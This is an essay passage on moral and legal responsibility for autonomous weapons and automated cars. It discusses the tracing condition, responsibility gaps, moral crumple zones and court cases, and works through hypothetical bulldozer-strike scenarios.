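The argument about moral agency concerns dignity. Sparrow, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, finds it disrespectful to kill someone when nobody has decided whether that person should live. Susanne Burri replies that a machine following its program is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Her comparison leaves out the person who released the machine. In D-14 that person did decide that tank crews should die, though he did not know which ones. Nobody decided that a bulldozer driver should die, but the same is true of a farmer killed by a stray shell, so the missing decision cannot be the whole objection to autonomous weapons.

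An arrangement can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Suppose an army makes a colonel who knows nothing about the weapon sign for every launch and accept all the blame. Investigators can then name someone responsible, but the colonel hardly deserves the blame, and his signature makes nobody safer. If engineers add a sensor that blocks most attacks on bulldozers, the farmer is safer, but it is no easier to say who should answer for the remaining attacks. A human who has to approve every shot at an incoming rocket keeps the decision with a moral agent, but may be too slow to save the people below.

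Outside war, people want control for other reasons. Someone who is denied a benefit may want an official who can explain and change the decision, even if software makes fewer errors than officials do. Voters may want to be able to vote out the people who run such software.

### The tracing condition

In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, the tracing condition deals most directly with who answers for an outcome. It starts from an ordinary idea about responsibility. If a driver causes a serious accident while too drunk to drive properly, we still hold him responsible, because he chose to drink when he was sober and knew he would be driving. His responsibility traces back to that choice. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

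Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases with several people and a machine. In their example, a pilot flies with a collision avoidance system that can steer the aircraft. The pilot normally defers to the system in a split-second emergency, but before the flight he has to check, or have others check, that it will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and later cannot avoid a collision, his responsibility traces back to the omission. If he did everything he should have and the designers had misunderstood their own system, responsibility may trace back to the designers.

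For a system to be under meaningful human control, at least one person involved in its design or use must meet two requirements:

1. She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
2. She understands, or is in a position to understand, that other people may justifiably blame her for those effects because of her role.

The first requirement asks a great deal of a commander. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general must consider before deploying an autonomous weapon:

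- its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with human-operated weapons, and whether civilians may be in the area
- whether it can comply with the law in that particular place
- whether the mission may need closer human supervision
- whether the general's staff could deactivate it immediately
- whether the enemy could tamper with it or take it over
- how well its operators are trained

In D-14 the answer to the fourth point is no, so a mistake on any of the other points is harder to correct. Designers have a matching duty to build systems that users can inspect without undue difficulty.

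A single person has to know how the weapon behaves and accept that they will answer for its use. Suppose the programmers know that the weapon confuses bulldozers with tanks, but assume that responsibility lies with the commanders. The commanders accept this, but they have had too little training and think the weapon recognises tanks reliably. Everyone may be acting in good faith, and the army as a whole has all the necessary knowledge, but nobody meets both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap.

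The words "in a position to understand" make the condition weaker than it first appears. A commander with a clear manual on her desk is in a position to understand the weapon even if she never opens it. Investigators can then trace a bad strike to her even though nobody on the mission understood the weapon before it flew. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing should ensure that some people are able and willing to prevent bad outcomes, as well as supply someone to blame, an aim that requires someone to have read the manual.

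Meeting the condition is also weak evidence about the person who launches the weapon, since an engineer a thousand miles away could be the one who meets it. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) argues that operators themselves must know that a system is reliable and suits the context. Its example is an expert archer who senses the wind changing and shoots during a lull. A soldier's knowledge has to stay accurate for the whole mission, much longer than the second or two the archer needs.

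Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, ask for stricter tracing that an outsider can inspect. They want a forward link, so that anyone making a morally important decision about a system knows at the time that she is responsible for it. They also want a backward link, so that an investigator can start from what the system did and readily find the human decisions that led to it. This requires logging decisions about design, policy and use.

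*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes writing advance control directives for weapons before deployment to establish moral and legal responsibility. A directive for D-14 might name the people who chose the square, approved the classifier and accepted the risk to civilians. It would be good evidence of who decided what, although, as with pressing a button, a person can sign a directive without thinking.

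### Sparrow's argument for a responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow argued that better records would not solve the problem if a weapon were autonomous enough. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not fairly responsible if they warned the army of the weapon's limitations. An autonomous weapon will in any case do things that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
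3. The commander is not fairly responsible if the weapon chooses its own targets, because her orders do not determine whom it attacks.
4. The weapon cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

The third step is the weakest when we apply it to D-14. The soldier's order determines the area, the time and the type of target, though not which vehicle the weapon hits. Sparrow knew that armies already hold officers responsible for long-range weapons that go astray, but he thought this would become unfair as the weapon's choices became more truly its own. Wood denies that a weapon with a fixed program has any choices of its own, and if he is right, Sparrow's reason for excusing the commander does not apply.

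There is another route to a gap, which depends on what the commander can know. Amoroso and Tamburrini take up Johannes Himmelreich's notion of *robust tracking control*. A commander has this control over an outcome if she can give an order such that:

- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them

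She might have robust tracking control over whether the weapon searches D-14 tonight, but not over whether it destroys a particular bulldozer, because in some similar situations it would recognise the bulldozer and leave it alone. Himmelreich allows that she may control only a probability. But Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that even this requires her to be confident that the battlefield resembles her picture of it, and in a confused fight she often cannot be.

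After a strike goes wrong, the commander can say that the classifier made a bizarre error she could not have expected. The programmers can say that nobody could test every battlefield, and the officials who reviewed the weapon can say that they played only a small part. If these claims are true, a court may find that nobody had the intent or knowledge needed for a war crime. Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject the idea that the state could close this gap by paying for all civilian damage. Payment repairs a loss but does not declare, as a criminal conviction does, that a particular person did wrong.

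Amoroso and Tamburrini are right that money cannot replace a conviction, but a death without a conviction is not always a responsibility gap. There is a gap only if someone *should* answer for the harm. A rifleman who takes every reasonable care and still mistakes a farmer for an enemy soldier may be guilty of nothing. Their argument is strongest where people allowed preventable ignorance to build up.

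Miller (2025) argues against Sparrow that politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon they know, or should know, is unpredictable are morally responsible if it does unjust harm. He accepts that there may still be a gap in the law.

### Whether releasing a weapon makes someone the author of every result

Wood thinks will-extending systems leave clear lines of responsibility because their results follow from what a person decided. He made a stronger claim in an earlier short reply to the philosopher Isaac Taylor (Wood, 2024). According to a summary of that reply, he holds that in almost all cases one or more people are responsible for decisions to deploy and for "everything following from those" decisions.

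The soldier certainly made the decision to deploy. It is less clear that he is the author of everything the weapon then does. Consider three results of the same release:

- The weapon destroys a tank that the soldier did not know was there. His order covered it, so this is his doing in the full sense.
- It destroys a bulldozer. He accepted that risk, and he has to justify having done so.
- An enemy takes over the weapon's software and flies it into a clinic. The attack would not have happened without the release, but few people would call him its author.

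A drunk driver is responsible for hitting someone because he could foresee that this might happen when he started drinking, even though he could not foresee whom he would hit or on which street. Similarly, a person who releases an autonomous weapon is responsible for a target selection that nobody foresaw in detail, provided it is of a *kind* that the person accepted or should have expected. For example, a soldier who knows that the weapon can misidentify bulldozers is responsible if it selects one as a target, even if he did not expect that particular bulldozer.

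Whether he answers for what happened to the clinic depends on what he knew about the danger of a takeover. If his technicians had warned him the day before and he launched anyway, the result traces back to him after all. If he had no warning and skipped no check he should have made, he still has to report what he did and help find out what went wrong, but punishing him would be unfair. Wood's "everything" correctly describes what he has to explain, but it is much too broad as a description of what he can be blamed for.

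### Sharing responsibility

Many people usually contribute to an autonomous weapon, and each can truthfully say that he did only part of the work. Miller argues that they can be jointly responsible. In his account, people act jointly if each intentionally does his own part, correctly believing that together they will achieve an end they share. Each is then responsible for his own part and, jointly with the others, for the result.

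Miller gives the example of a drone strike in which a soldier on the ground reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. Analysts confirm this from the drone's pictures, the commander gives the order and the operator fires. Although the analysts did not kill anyone themselves and the operator did not identify the target, the operator would not have fired without the analysts' finding, which they made so that he could act on it. Miller concludes that they are all jointly responsible for the killing. Having orders does not remove a subordinate's responsibility, because he pulls the trigger freely and should refuse to carry out an unlawful strike.

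Joint responsibility fits a crew that works together on one strike better than it fits an engineer who trained the weapon's classifier three years before anyone had heard of D-14. She may not share the crew's goal of destroying those tanks, and may even have thought the army would use her program only for training. Miller assigns designers and manufacturers a share of the responsibility if they knew that the weapon was unpredictable. But that argument depends on what each of them knew, and the idea of joint action adds little to it.

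More usefully, he suggests assigning responsibility in advance. An institution can redesign its roles to include duties that nobody had before. An army could make one officer responsible for approving every change to a classifier and another for telling the crews about it. If a crew then flew with a program it had not been told about, a specific officer would have been responsible for preventing that. This would close the gap in responsibility between the programmers and the commanders in the earlier example.

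Miller also thinks there may be grounds for holding a whole unit criminally liable for a very bad outcome. He would define the unit as the members who were jointly at fault, including those who failed to stop or report the others, and would generally punish commanders more severely than subordinates. This definition excludes blameless members, but a court has to work out who was at fault before it can identify the unit. Miller would not use this scheme to justify the weapon in D-14, since he thinks armies should never use lethal weapons off the loop.

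### Blame on the nearest human

Shared responsibility can also fall on one person, often the one with the least power. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator, who had little control over what happened, absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The phrase has since entered discussions of design, as in TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023).

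In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Crash investigators found that its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for whenever the computer was driving. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

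The driver was partly to blame, because her job was to watch the road and she was not doing it. But the company had chosen the software and the brakes, and had designed a job in which one person watched a car drive itself for hours. The criminal case dealt only with the driver's failure, which is the pattern Elish describes.

A rule that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adapt from earlier work on human-machine systems helps in such cases:

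responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should have authority only over what they are able to do, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. A driver may have full authority to take the wheel, but if the car warns her one second before a collision, she is unable to respond in time, and it is unfair to hold her responsible for failing to steer. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say the same of a manager who has the final word on whom to hire but just signs what the software recommends. This does not apply if he had the time and the files to check the recommendations but chose not to.

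The rule does not excuse whoever created the operator's situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recall an example in which a captain tells a man named Jim to choose one prisoner to die, or else all of them will. The philosopher Frances Kamm traces responsibility for the death to the captain, who left Jim only terrible options. A commander who gives an operator three seconds to judge each target is in some ways like the captain, although the commander may have had no better choice if missiles were on their way.

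### How the law treats drivers

Courts and legislators have been dividing responsibility between people and automatic devices for much longer on the roads than in war. In *State v Packin* (1969), a New Jersey driver appealed against a speeding conviction and blamed his cruise control. The court upheld the conviction, reasoning that a motorist who hands a task to an automatic device is still driving, and is responsible if the device fails to do what the law requires of him. This is close to Wood's view of weapons. The rule was fair for a man who could see his speedometer and press the brake at any time, but we can't infer from it who should answer for a device that nobody can override.

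American policy later diverged on weapons and cars. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, contrast the Pentagon's insistence on human judgement with Department of Transportation guidance that no longer assumed a human driver. Some states nevertheless continued to require safety drivers. Firlej and Taeihagh also distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which is justified trust in its performance.

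Juries have recently begun to divide the blame for crashes of partly automated cars. In 2023 a California jury cleared Tesla in a case about a fatal crash. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided differently about a crash in Florida in 2019. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it when his Tesla, with its Autopilot system engaged, ran through a junction, killed a young woman and badly injured her companion. The jury put 67 per cent of the responsibility on the driver and 33 per cent on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about:

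$129 million × 0.33 ≈ $43 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The company blamed the driver alone and said it would appeal. Under the verdict, a user and a maker can share responsibility, so the driver's serious fault did not clear the company.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by settling who is responsible before any crash. The government can authorise a car as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. While the authorised feature is engaged, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and is not criminally liable for how the car drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the company that obtained the authorisation answers to regulators.

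Despite her immunity, she must still insure the car and be fit to take over. If the car prompts her to take over with adequate notice, she becomes responsible as a driver again when the notice period ends. The government aims to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it divides these duties in practice.

The Act follows the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability. It specifies when the user may stop watching, excuses her for that period, and names a company in advance that is responsible instead. An earlier Act, from 2018, requires the car's insurer to pay the victim's claim before anyone has settled who was at fault.

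Armies have nothing quite like this. A car maker can describe the roads and speeds at which its car is safe, and a regulator can test the claim. But in war, an enemy will try to create conditions that no one has tested. Soldiers also use weapons to kill people, so "safe" cannot mean the same thing. An army could still borrow the method by stating before a mission who answers for the classifier, who answers for the choice of place and time, and when their responsibility begins.

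### A bulldozer struck at night

Suppose that the soldier plans a one-hour mission against tanks in D-14, starting at midnight. Scouts have watched the square for several nights. They report that a farmer keeps a bulldozer in his yard and has not used it after dark, so the soldier puts the chance of its being out at 5 per cent. The weapon ignores vehicles whose engines are off. In realistic tests, its two sensors together led it to attack 30 per cent of the working bulldozers that it met. The chance that the mission will hit the farmer's bulldozer is therefore:

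0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015

The soldier judges that the tanks are important enough to justify a 1.5 per cent risk, and his commander agrees. At half past twelve a ditch floods, the farmer takes out the bulldozer to clear it, and the weapon kills him.

| Step | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|
| Control of a tool | The soldier could choose whether, where and when to release the weapon, but could not redirect or stop it afterwards. |
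| Comparison | A mine also picks its victim unattended, but it stays in one place, so the comparison does not settle the case. |
| Limits before release | One square, one hour, a known error rate and a recent survey. |
| The system's own selection | It selected an object outside the class he had named, through an error he knew it could make. |
| State of the human | He planned the mission himself, using information that he had checked. |
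| Tracing | He knew what the weapon could do and accepted that he would answer for it. |

The soldier controlled the deployment and the level of risk, but not whether the weapon hit this bulldozer. Wood would call this meaningful human control. Frankfurt's test implies that the soldier lacked such control for the half hour after the release. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not have allowed the mission without an agreed exception, because no human approved the target.

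The soldier has to explain his decision, and the farmer's family has a strong moral claim to compensation. He does not seem to deserve punishment, since he took serious precautions and the risk was small. That could change if a drone with a human operator could have done the same job that night. The law of armed conflict requires people who plan attacks to take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, so the soldier and his commander would need a good reason for not using the drone.

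**No survey of the area.** Now suppose that the soldier sent no scouts, while everything else stayed the same. The true risk in D-14 is still 1.5 per cent, but he does not know it. He would have launched just as readily over a busier square. If half the squares he might have attacked have a 5 per cent chance of a working bulldozer and half have a 45 per cent chance, the average is 25 per cent, and his average risk of hitting one is:

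0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075

That is five times the figure for D-14. On Shepherd's account, he has less control over sparing civilians because his way of choosing missions succeeds less often. He also fails the first part of the tracing condition, unless someone who could have sent scouts but didn't still counts as "in a position to understand".

He is now to blame for taking a risk he had not examined. It is harder to say whether he is to blame for the death. A survey would have reported that the bulldozer stayed in its yard at night, and he would have launched anyway. If the scouts would instead have seen the farmer working at midnight, the death is a direct result of the missing survey. A disciplinary board could reasonably punish the omission in both cases, because soldiers who skip surveys will sooner or later kill someone a survey would have saved.

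In another version, the soldier does everything he did at first, but that afternoon a contractor installs a new classifier without telling anyone. It finds more tanks but also leads to attacks on 90 per cent of working bulldozers. The real risk has risen to 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5 per cent, while the soldier still believes it is 1.5 per cent.

He has lost control of the risk without knowing it. He still chose the square and the hour, but his test results are for a different program. The contractor determined how the weapon would recognise a tank but knew nothing about D-14. Unless someone else knew about both, nobody met the tracing condition.

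The soldier is not to blame if he had no way to discover the change. If the screen showed a version number that he was supposed to check, he is at fault, like the pilot who skipped his inspection. Otherwise, the blame falls on whoever released the update without notice and on the officers who let a contractor alter a weapon in that way. If they all say that telling the crews was someone else's job, the fault lies largely with those who should have assigned that job.

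An investigator should also ask whether the weapon would have attacked the bulldozer without the update. If the new classifier misidentifies every bulldozer that the old one did, the chance is 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one in three. If the weapon transmitted its sensor readings, she can find out by running them through the old program. Even if the old program would have made the same mistake, the people who secretly sent the update exposed the farmer to three times the approved risk.

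**A target list proposed by software.** Finally, suppose a program analyses drone pictures and gives the soldier a list of parked vehicles to attack. It has mislabelled the bulldozer in the farmer's yard as a tank. The soldier approves the list in under a minute, and the weapon is set to attack whatever stands at the listed positions. The weapon destroys the bulldozer and kills the farmer, who is repairing it.

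This time he left the weapon no choice of target, and it hit exactly what he approved, so by the simplest standards his control was better than in the first version. But he had offloaded to the program, in Wood's sense, the decision that the object in the yard was a tank. The scouts had identified it as a bulldozer in a report that was on his desk.

He is more to blame than in any of the other versions, because he had the time, the authority and the information to prevent the death. If his commander had given him forty lists to approve in an hour and kept the scouts' report from him, the commander would bear most of the blame. Testing the weapon again would not help in either case, because it followed the list.
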